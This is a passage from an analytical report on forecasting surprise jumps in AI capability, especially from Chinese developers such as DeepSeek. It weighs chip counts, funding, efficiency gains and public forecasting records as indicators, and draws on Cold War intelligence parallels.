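Estimates of the group's total spending on hardware differ by a factor of about ten. The low figure is the $165 million for the two Firefly clusters. The high figure comes from SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on servers, plus $944 million to operate them. Patel and colleagues believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shared with High-Flyer. About 10,000 of these were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s, which Nvidia could not legally sell to China.

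The two figures can both be right, because the lower one stops in 2021. But SemiAnalysis bases its estimate on its own commercial model of the chip market, so outsiders can't easily check it. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, went further, claiming on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s and was hiding them because of the export ban. Baptista reported that Wang gave no evidence. Patel and colleagues also rejected Wang's version, because the Hopper generation includes weaker chips made for the Chinese market.

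An analyst could have found the larger estimate at least three weeks before R1 appeared. Schneider and colleagues had quoted Patel's guess of 50,000 chips in their introduction to the Liang interview, which ArnoldIT's *Chinese AI Lab Deepseek Grinds Ahead…Allegedly* (2024) discussed on 31 December.

### What funding rounds would have missed

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, 17 months after R1, so an analyst who followed funding rounds would have found none before the release. Liang had talked to investors in 2023, and he told 于 that many venture capitalists were wary because they needed a product and a way to sell their stakes, while he wanted to put research first. Venture funding largely reflects how investors rate a company as a business, and DeepSeek did not look like a good business.

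Spending by DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, was a better clue. According to the Jamestown Foundation, a Chinese newspaper reported in July 2024 that High-Flyer's initial investment in DeepSeek might have come to 3 billion yuan (about $410 million). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that same month that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

Even the 2026 round was hard to observe. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, reported on 17 June that it had closed, but DeepSeek never announced it. Documents appeared a month later, when Anhui Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker, told the stock exchange about a fund it had invested in. The fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 per cent of DeepSeek, which implies that the whole company is worth about 351 billion yuan ($52 billion), according to Reuters' *Chinese filing implies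 DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). The Decoder reported that about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan raised came from Liang himself, so "outside money" is only partly accurate. Reports of the October round differ on its size, with one giving $15.8 billion and trend's *DeepSeek erhält 12 Mrd. Dollar für KI-Entwicklung* giving $12 billion.

Large funding rounds at two young American laboratories have so far been poor predictors of capability jumps. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, raised $1 billion that September and about $2 billion more the following spring. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in mid-2025. By the end of 2025, Safe Superintelligence had released no model, and Thinking Machines had released a tool for adapting other companies'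 open models. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, neither laboratory had a model that scored higher on the ECI. Under the two-year rule used for state recognition, the period for Safe Superintelligence ended in September 2026, apparently without a release, and the period for Thinking Machines ends in mid-2027.

Safe Superintelligence is hard to grade because it has said it will sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. It has shown no results, though it may have made far more progress than that suggests. But its funding was also smaller than it looked. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million to train, so Safe Superintelligence's first billion dollars would have paid for about two such runs, with almost nothing left for staff or experiments.

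### Chips at xAI and Meta

Elon Musk's xAI had a visible computing cluster before its rapid rise. The company started its Colossus data centre in Memphis in July 2024 with about 100,000 H100 chips. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's database to use more than 10^26 calculations in training. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about five times as many. Its training took an estimated 246 million chip-hours, or more than three months on Colossus at its original size.

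Colossus counts as a successful predictor because Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index about a year later. The cluster was less useful for predicting how long that success would last, and by July 2026 Kimi K3 had overtaken every xAI model.

Meta had far more chips than xAI and did worse. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would own 350,000 H100s by the end of the year. Meta spent about $39 billion on capital projects in 2024, yet the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 disappointed developers. Meta's largest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but did not clearly beat the best models from competing laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). An analyst who ranked companies by chips in 2024 would have expected more from Meta than from xAI.

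Meta also uses its chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram, which partly explains the shortfall. Outside estimates from mid-2025 split the chips about equally between this work and frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Half of Meta's supply was still a great deal, so the recommendation systems can't be the only cause.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips each frontier laboratory uses itself, measured in H100 equivalents. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 615,000 for xAI. The top three are also the three companies that set every ECI record up to June 2026, which is good evidence that computing power matters at the frontier.

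Epoch's list is weaker evidence that computing power predicts success. Epoch published its estimates nine months after the date they describe, and the estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million. Successful developers can also afford more chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it signed large new computing contracts that April. The list also contains no Chinese developers, so it would not have helped anyone find DeepSeek or Moonshot.

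### How efficiency loosens the link

Amodei's argument about DeepSeek's costs depended on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to 16-fold or more, partly because researchers measure different things. Mertens and colleagues found that techniques shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold between the first and last periods of their data. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5-fold a year.

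Among major developers, the compute needed by the smallest model that could reach a fixed, fairly low score fell by a factor of 50 in at most 26 months, or at least a factor of 6 per year. When small developers are included, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000, or more than a factor of 60 per year. The second rate probably doesn't apply to the frontier, where no larger model exists for a small one to learn from.

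Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's computing power. To match the leader's present model, it has to wait until efficiency has improved tenfold. The wait in years is the logarithm of 10 divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. If efficiency triples every year, the wait is 2.1 years, or about 25 months. The last column of the table shows how much sooner the developer matches that model if it also doubles its computing power every year.

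| Yearly efficiency gain | Months to reach the leader's present level | Months if computing power also doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 15 |
| 6 times | 15 | 11 |
| 16 times | 10 | 8 |

An analyst who knew the exact number of chips could therefore still not predict to within a year when the developer will catch up. The calculation also generously assumes that the developer learns every new technique as soon as anyone else does. It covers only catching up to the leader's present level, and the leader, which benefits from the same techniques, will have advanced by then.

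The same arithmetic can convert a delay into a difference in computing power. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about 8.5 months behind the frontier in April 2026. A developer would be that far behind with 46 per cent of the leader's computing power if efficiency improved threefold each year, or with 14 per cent if it improved sixteenfold. DeepSeek could therefore have reached its position on the ECI with very different numbers of chips.

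Efficiency gains can also mean that the largest training run doesn't produce the best model. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older, weaker GPT-4.5. Before about September 2024, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as for the training that follows. New methods for training reasoning models then made that later training much more productive.

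In Epoch's illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the second stage could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on the second stage. OpenAI could then train a smaller model and still beat GPT-4.5 on tasks such as coding. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an Epoch analyst, said he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

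This weakens the finding by Mertens and colleagues about the frontier, because GPT-4.5 was the best model in their last period and a model with a smaller training run surpassed it within six months. Chips still mattered, because the new methods took many experiments to develop. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch's reading of press reports. The company's total supply of chips was a better guide to GPT-5's capability than the size of the model's final training run.

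### What outsiders can observe in late 2026

Data centres are large and slow to build, so satellite images and construction records can reveal new capacity long before anyone trains a model there. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (December 2025), Lee estimated that the largest site could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. This forecast gives analysts two years' notice of the site's computing capacity, but doesn't tell them what AI developers will achieve with it.

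Company disclosures provide some of the missing data. OpenAI has said that its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses these figures to estimate the number of chips, assuming that they cover computing equipment but not cooling. The estimate also depends on which chips OpenAI was using. No other frontier laboratory has published a comparable series.

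Export and production figures are less useful for finding one company. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had made over a million chips for the Chinese market in nine months, but a national total doesn't identify the buyers. Official records omit smuggled chips, and a Chinese developer can rent computing power abroad. If SemiAnalysis was right about DeepSeek's 10,000 H100s, a tally of legal sales would have missed them.

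Renting also makes it hard to tell who is using computing power in the United States. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Satellite images of Memphis would have looked the same before and after the deal, so an analyst who assumed that xAI used all the computing power it owned would have overestimated xAI's supply and underestimated Anthropic's.

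It is even harder to know how a laboratory uses its chips. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after using a larger share for research in 2024. Epoch AI adds that most of the 2024 total went to experiments rather than final training runs. These proportions come from press reports, and they can change within months if a product becomes popular.

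The Colossus deal has a known date, so it might help to predict when a jump will come. Colossus 1 equaled about a quarter of all the computing power Anthropic had used in December, and Claude Fable 5.2, a possible frontier jump, followed six months after Epoch's report. But demand for Anthropic's existing models was rising rapidly that spring, so an analyst who learned of the deal in May could not tell whether the company wanted the chips to train a much better model or to meet that demand.

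## Forecasts and warnings made in advance

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, searched foreign journals for recent papers on nuclear fission and found that scientists in Britain, the United States and Germany had published none for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026). He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Western Allies must both be working on a bomb.

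Flyorov could interpret the silence because he worked on fission and knew how active the field had been. But he could not tell from it how far any country had got. German papers had disappeared along with American ones, yet when Flyorov and other Soviet scientists went to Germany in 1945, they found that its project had not advanced very far, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The warning may also have had little effect. The Linda Hall Library credits the letter with starting the Soviet bomb programme, but the museum says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it.

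### The CIA's estimate of the first Soviet bomb

After the Second World War, American analysts hoped to follow Soviet nuclear research through published papers (Steury, 2005, *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*). Most of them were physicists and engineers, many from the American bomb project. Soviet secrecy made this impossible, and by March 1948 CIA officers abroad were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the country. Without these technical signals, the analysts had to rely on ecosystem indicators, namely uranium supplies, industrial capacity and the size of known facilities.

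CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter told President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that mid-1950 was the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the earliest date and just under four years before the most probable one. Riekhof and Lin cite this memorandum for their claim that the test came at least five years early, but neither date supports it. They may have counted the five years from the memorandum to mid-1953 by mistake.

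The analysts' estimate became less accurate over time. In October 1946 they gave a range of 1950 to 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953. They last repeated the dates of mid-1950 and mid-1953 on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

The analysts trusted prewar geological surveys suggesting that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium ore. They also believed that Western export controls were depriving Soviet scientists of equipment. Many observers later made a similar assumption about Chinese AI developers and advanced chips.

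Better evidence came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 an informant there reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The calcium could help extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of a non-nuclear use for so much of it. The analysts calculated that it was enough for 60 tons of uranium a month, but discounted the result because the surveys implied that the Soviet Union did not have that much ore.

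According to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, Hillenkoetter later denied that the CIA had been taken by surprise, saying it had been wrong by only a "few months". This is roughly true of the mid-1950 date, but he had described that as the earliest date that was even remotely possible. A forecaster who gives two dates without probabilities can later cite whichever proved more accurate.

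### Forecasts about Chinese models

The Brier score makes this kind of excuse harder. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

In October 2024 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, asked whether a Chinese model would reach the top three on Chatbot Arena within a year. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by asking users to compare their answers. The question, *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), drew 88 forecasters. It listed Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu as examples of Chinese developers, but not DeepSeek.

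The crowd's estimate was 24 per cent on about 22 November, down 4 points since the end of October, according to a copy of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. DeepSeek had released its R1-Lite preview two days earlier. R1 ranked third on 23 January 2025, and the question closed with the crowd's forecast at 30 per cent.

People on Metaculus, another forecasting site, were much more confident about a longer period. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) attracted 136 forecasters, and *Will there be a frontier Chinese AI model before 2027* (Metaculus) attracted 37.

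| Question | Crowd forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory in China before 2026 | 83% | Yes, May 2024 | 0.03 |
| Frontier Chinese model before 2027 | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Chinese model in Arena's top three, forecast in November 2024 | 24% | Yes, January 2025 | 0.58 |
| The same question, final forecast | 30% | Yes, January 2025 | 0.49 |

The crowds expected a Chinese developer to reach the frontier eventually, but not as soon as one did. On the question closest to the DeepSeek surprise, the 30 per cent forecast scored worse than a forecast of 50 per cent would have. One bad score doesn't prove that the forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 30 per cent chance do happen.

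The good scores may also overstate the forecasters' skill. At least one related question, Metaculus' *When will a Chinese AI Lab train a model with at least* (2023), set a fairly low bar for "frontier", requiring only about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. It resolved on the same day as the question about a frontier laboratory, so the two may have shared a threshold. All the questions in the table also resolved yes. A question can resolve yes as soon as the event occurs but usually can't resolve no until the deadline, so an early count of results will overstate the accuracy of anyone who tends to answer yes.

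Crowds are also less accurate than the best forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested language models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the crowd, but a group of expert forecasters did significantly better than the models.

A forecasting question's exact rules can matter as much as the forecast. In *Will a Chinese-made AI beat o3's December score on Frontier Math*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, traders put the chance at 23 per cent in July 2025 and 15 per cent by December. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems, and the market counted only scores that Epoch AI had verified. A Chinese model could therefore have been good enough to beat o3's score but not have counted because Epoch AI had not verified its result.

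### Annual predictions and trend lines

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review linked to the investment firm Air Street, has published predictions since 2018 and graded them a year later. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

In October 2024 its authors predicted, without naming a developer, that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks. R1 did so about three months later, by small margins and on DeepSeek's own figures. For example, it scored 79.8 per cent on a 2024 mathematics contest, against 79.2 for o1. The forecast was good on both the event and its timing, although the ECI places R1 below o1 overall.

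A 2021 forecast predicted that Anthropic would publish work on the level of GPT and become a third major centre of research on artificial general intelligence. Anthropic was less than a year old and had no commercial model, so the forecasters probably relied heavily on its founders' reputation. They marked the prediction a miss in 2022, but less than two years later Anthropic set the ECI record. This is among the better evidence for talent as an indicator, because the forecasters identified the company in advance, although they were wrong about when it would succeed. They attribute their misses in general to "timing, more than direction".

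The State of AI Report's treatment of Kimi K3 shows why forecasters need to set their scoring rules beforehand. In 2025 the report predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. Its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* stated that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar". But its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counted the prediction as correct because K3 had led Arena's web development ranking, while conceding that this was not an overall lead.

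Under the stricter rule, K3's result would have been a miss, lowering the authors' score for that year from 45 to 35 per cent, with half credit for partial hits. They don't usually seem to grade generously. A year earlier, a LessWrong reviewer called their grading "tough but fair" in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025).

Trend lines can also give very different forecasts from similar data. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) measured how many months open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result. When he repeated the analysis for 18 benchmarks, the average gap stayed at just under five months, although the gap in coding fell from 15 months to one or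 two.

MiniMax happened to release M4 on 3 December, but the company acknowledged that the model was well behind the best models from outside China. Dborin's second, flatter line was more accurate. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on the ECI.

### Experts who expect too little

Forecasts of how quickly scores will rise have a clearer pattern of error. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

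*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An earlier study by the same institute found that both AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in previous forecasting tournaments, had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

Because experts usually underestimate AI progress, an analyst can correct for the error by expecting faster progress than they do. This would have made R1's score less surprising, but it would not have helped anyone choose between DeepSeek and Alibaba, because it raises expectations for both.

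### Waiting for DeepSeek's next model

After R1, DeepSeek was the obvious company to watch, but the date of its next major release was hard to predict. In February 2025 Reuters reported that DeepSeek had planned to release R2, the successor to R1, in early May and now wanted to release it sooner. DeepSeek had not released R2 by the end of May, and by August the *Financial Times* was reporting technical problems with Huawei's chips.

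The press then turned to V4, reporting in February 2026 that DeepSeek was preparing to launch it as other Chinese companies released products around the Spring Festival. In March many people mistook Hunter Alpha, a model Xiaomi had released anonymously, for a test of V4. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, more than nine weeks after the holiday and almost a year after R2 was first expected.

The early reports may have described DeepSeek's plans accurately, since companies often miss their own deadlines. But a prediction that a model is coming soon will eventually be right if repeated often enough. A newspaper that announced every month from May 2025 to April 2026 that DeepSeek's next flagship would appear that month would have been wrong 11 times and right once. If it had stated a probability of 90 per cent each time, its average Brier score, where lower is better, would have been 0.74. A forecaster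 who said 10 per cent every month would have scored 0.08.

Knowing the company was also not enough to predict how good the model would be. V4 Pro was much further behind the frontier than R1, so even a reader who knew the correct date could have prepared for a model as close to the frontier as R1 had been.

### Whether Jamestown's prediction could fail

The Jamestown Foundation predicted that the next "DeepSeek event" was "likely" to come from a similarly well-connected company. It set no deadline, so the passage of time alone cannot prove the prediction wrong. It also did not define "event" or "similar", so a supporter and a critic could disagree about whether almost any case fits the prediction.

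Jamestown's wording would not settle whether Kimi K3 fits its prediction. A supporter could cite Alibaba's backing of Moonshot and the founders' Tsinghua background. A critic could reply that Moonshot's founder had not attended the premier's symposium, or that K3 was further from the frontier than R1 and so was not a comparable event. A comparable advance by unknown engineers with no wealthy backer or links to a leading university could probably refute the prediction, but few serious developers fit that description.

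For the same reason, the prediction would be weak evidence even if it came true. If nine out of ten serious Chinese developers have such a network, the next surprise would come from one of them 90 per cent of the time even if affiliations made no difference. American intelligence agencies use "likely" for a chance of 55 to 80 per cent. If Jamestown used the word that way, its forecast would fall below that 90 per cent and imply that well-connected developers were less likely to succeed than isolated ones, which is surely not what it meant.

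Jamestown could fix most of this by naming five companies with strong affiliations. It could also give the probability that one of them will produce the next surprise by the end of 2028, and define a surprise using a particular index. Readers could then compare its choices with five other developers of similar size.

It may be unfair to demand this of a short article written to help analysts decide where to look. An exercise that makes no forecasts can still be useful for exploring possibilities, but it cannot show that its methods predict anything. The Hoover Institution (2026), for example, says its June retreat on technological surprise was "not designed to make specific forecasts".

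### A test that someone could score

A fair test starts with a list of developers fixed before anyone knows how they will perform. The list should include an entry for "any other company", because the next unexpected entrant may not exist yet. An analyst then records each indicator with the date outsiders could first see it. If a government publishes its list of certificate recipients months after the awards, the analyst should use the publication date.

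Forecasters also need to define a surprise in advance. One option is a release that puts its developer among the top three companies on the ECI for the first time. The rules should specify the version of the index, because both Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis changed their methods in the autumn of 2026. Arena scores would give a different impression of the same developers. In March 2026 Anthropic led Alibaba by 1,503 to 1,449, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer Alibaba's model in about 42 per cent of comparisons with Anthropic's.

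Each forecaster then publishes a probability for every developer, and someone else grades the results. Suppose there are ten developers and exactly one will surprise. A forecaster with no useful information gives each 10 per cent. The developer that surprises contributes 0.9 squared, or 0.81, and the other nine contribute 0.01 each. The total is 0.90, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.09.

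Now suppose two of the developers have a promising indicator, such as a large chip cluster. A second forecaster gives these two 40 per cent each and the other eight 2.5 per cent each.

| Forecast | A marked developer surprises | An unmarked developer surprises |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for each developer | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 40% for each marked developer, 2.5% for the rest | 0.0525 | 0.1275 |

If a marked developer surprises, it contributes 0.36, the other marked developer contributes 0.16, and the eight unmarked ones contribute 0.005 together. The total is 0.525, which divided by ten developers gives a score of 0.0525. If an unmarked developer surprises, it contributes about 0.95 and the two marked ones add 0.32. The score rises to 0.1275, which is worse than that of a forecast made with no information.

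The gain and the loss are both 0.0375, so the indicator has to be right more than half the time for the second forecaster to score better on average. That is demanding, since two developers picked at random would include the surprise only 20 per cent of the time. If the marked pair includes it exactly half the time, the indicator is a good one, but someone who trusts it as much as the second forecaster does gains nothing from it. Lower probabilities of 25 per cent for each marked developer and 6.25 per cent for each of the others would then give an average score of about 0.084, which beats the uninformed forecast.

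One surprise is too few to judge an indicator by, because a useless one would still beat the uninformed forecast 20 per cent of the time. Over five surprises, it would do so only about 6 per cent of the time, because it would have to be right at least three times. Surprises on the scale of R1 have come roughly once a year or less, so a reliable test could take most of a decade. Analysts could get results sooner by also forecasting smaller events, such as which developer will next lead the open-weight models, although an indicator that works for these might not work for larger jumps.

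A real test also has to allow for years with no surprise. In such a year, the uninformed forecast above would score 0.01 and the confident one 0.0325. Forecasters who think a quiet year is possible should therefore lower all their probabilities. This forces them to consider when a surprise will come as well as who will cause it.

The most useful comparison would be between a forecaster who sees only technical signals and one who also sees ecosystem indicators. In December 2024, the first would have had DeepSeek's papers, the R1-Lite preview and then V3, while the second would also have known about High-Flyer's chips and staff. If the second made better forecasts over many rounds, that would show that ecosystem indicators add predictive value. If not, the indicators would only point to developers whose models already deserved attention.

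### How developers respond to being watched

Companies, unlike storms, can change their behaviour in response to forecasters' methods. Suppose an indicator is present in 80 per cent of developers that produce surprise jumps in capability and 10 per cent of those that don't. Its likelihood ratio is 8. If half the developers in each group that lack the indicator learn to display it, the shares become 90 and 55 per cent, and the ratio falls to about 1.6.

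In one documented example, many firms reported just enough research spending to qualify for China's high-tech enterprise programme by relabelling ordinary expenses. Agents who help companies win Chinese subsidies weaken another indicator in the same way. Companies that want investors or government customers have a strong incentive to advertise such awards.

State ties can also hurt a company. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. Developers that need American chips or foreign customers therefore have reason to play down their state ties, while those that sell mainly to Chinese ministries have reason to exaggerate them, so a count of visible ties may partly reflect where a company hopes to do business.

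Other developers now disclose less about their work. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. In 2018, the *State of AI Report* predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns. It counted the prediction as correct after OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small safety organisation in California, made secrecy its default. That grade is generous because, although both organisations did restrict publication, their main stated concern was the danger of the technology.

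Staff and projects are fairly easy to obscure. Luo Fuli was credited as an independent researcher, and Xiaomi tested Hunter Alpha anonymously, so an outsider counting Xiaomi's researchers and releases would have missed both. Neither case proves an intention to mislead, since Luo may not yet have been an employee and developers often test models anonymously.

Chips are harder to count when a developer has a legal reason to hide them. Even if SemiAnalysis was right about DeepSeek's H100s, DeepSeek could hardly have confirmed it, so the company's silence does not show whether the claim was true.

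Flyorov's method works less well against people who expect it. A laboratory that knows its rivals are watching for it to stop publishing can keep releasing minor papers while withholding the important ones. Riekhof and Lin describe a similar deception by the Russian army, which disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as training exercises.

The most reliable indicators are those that are hard to fake. A company can announce a cluster without building one, but a working data centre needs buildings, cooling and a large supply of electricity, all of which leave physical traces. The calcium from Bitterfeld was convincing evidence for the same reason. Shipping records connected it to a Soviet uranium plant, and wartime aerial photographs confirmed that the factory could produce such quantities. But a developer can still hide its use of computing power by renting it from someone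 else.

A good open-weight model is even harder to fake, provided outsiders test it on questions its developer has never seen. Such tests show what the released model can do, although the developer could still be concealing a better one. DeepSeek's V2 gave outsiders this kind of evidence eight months before R1.
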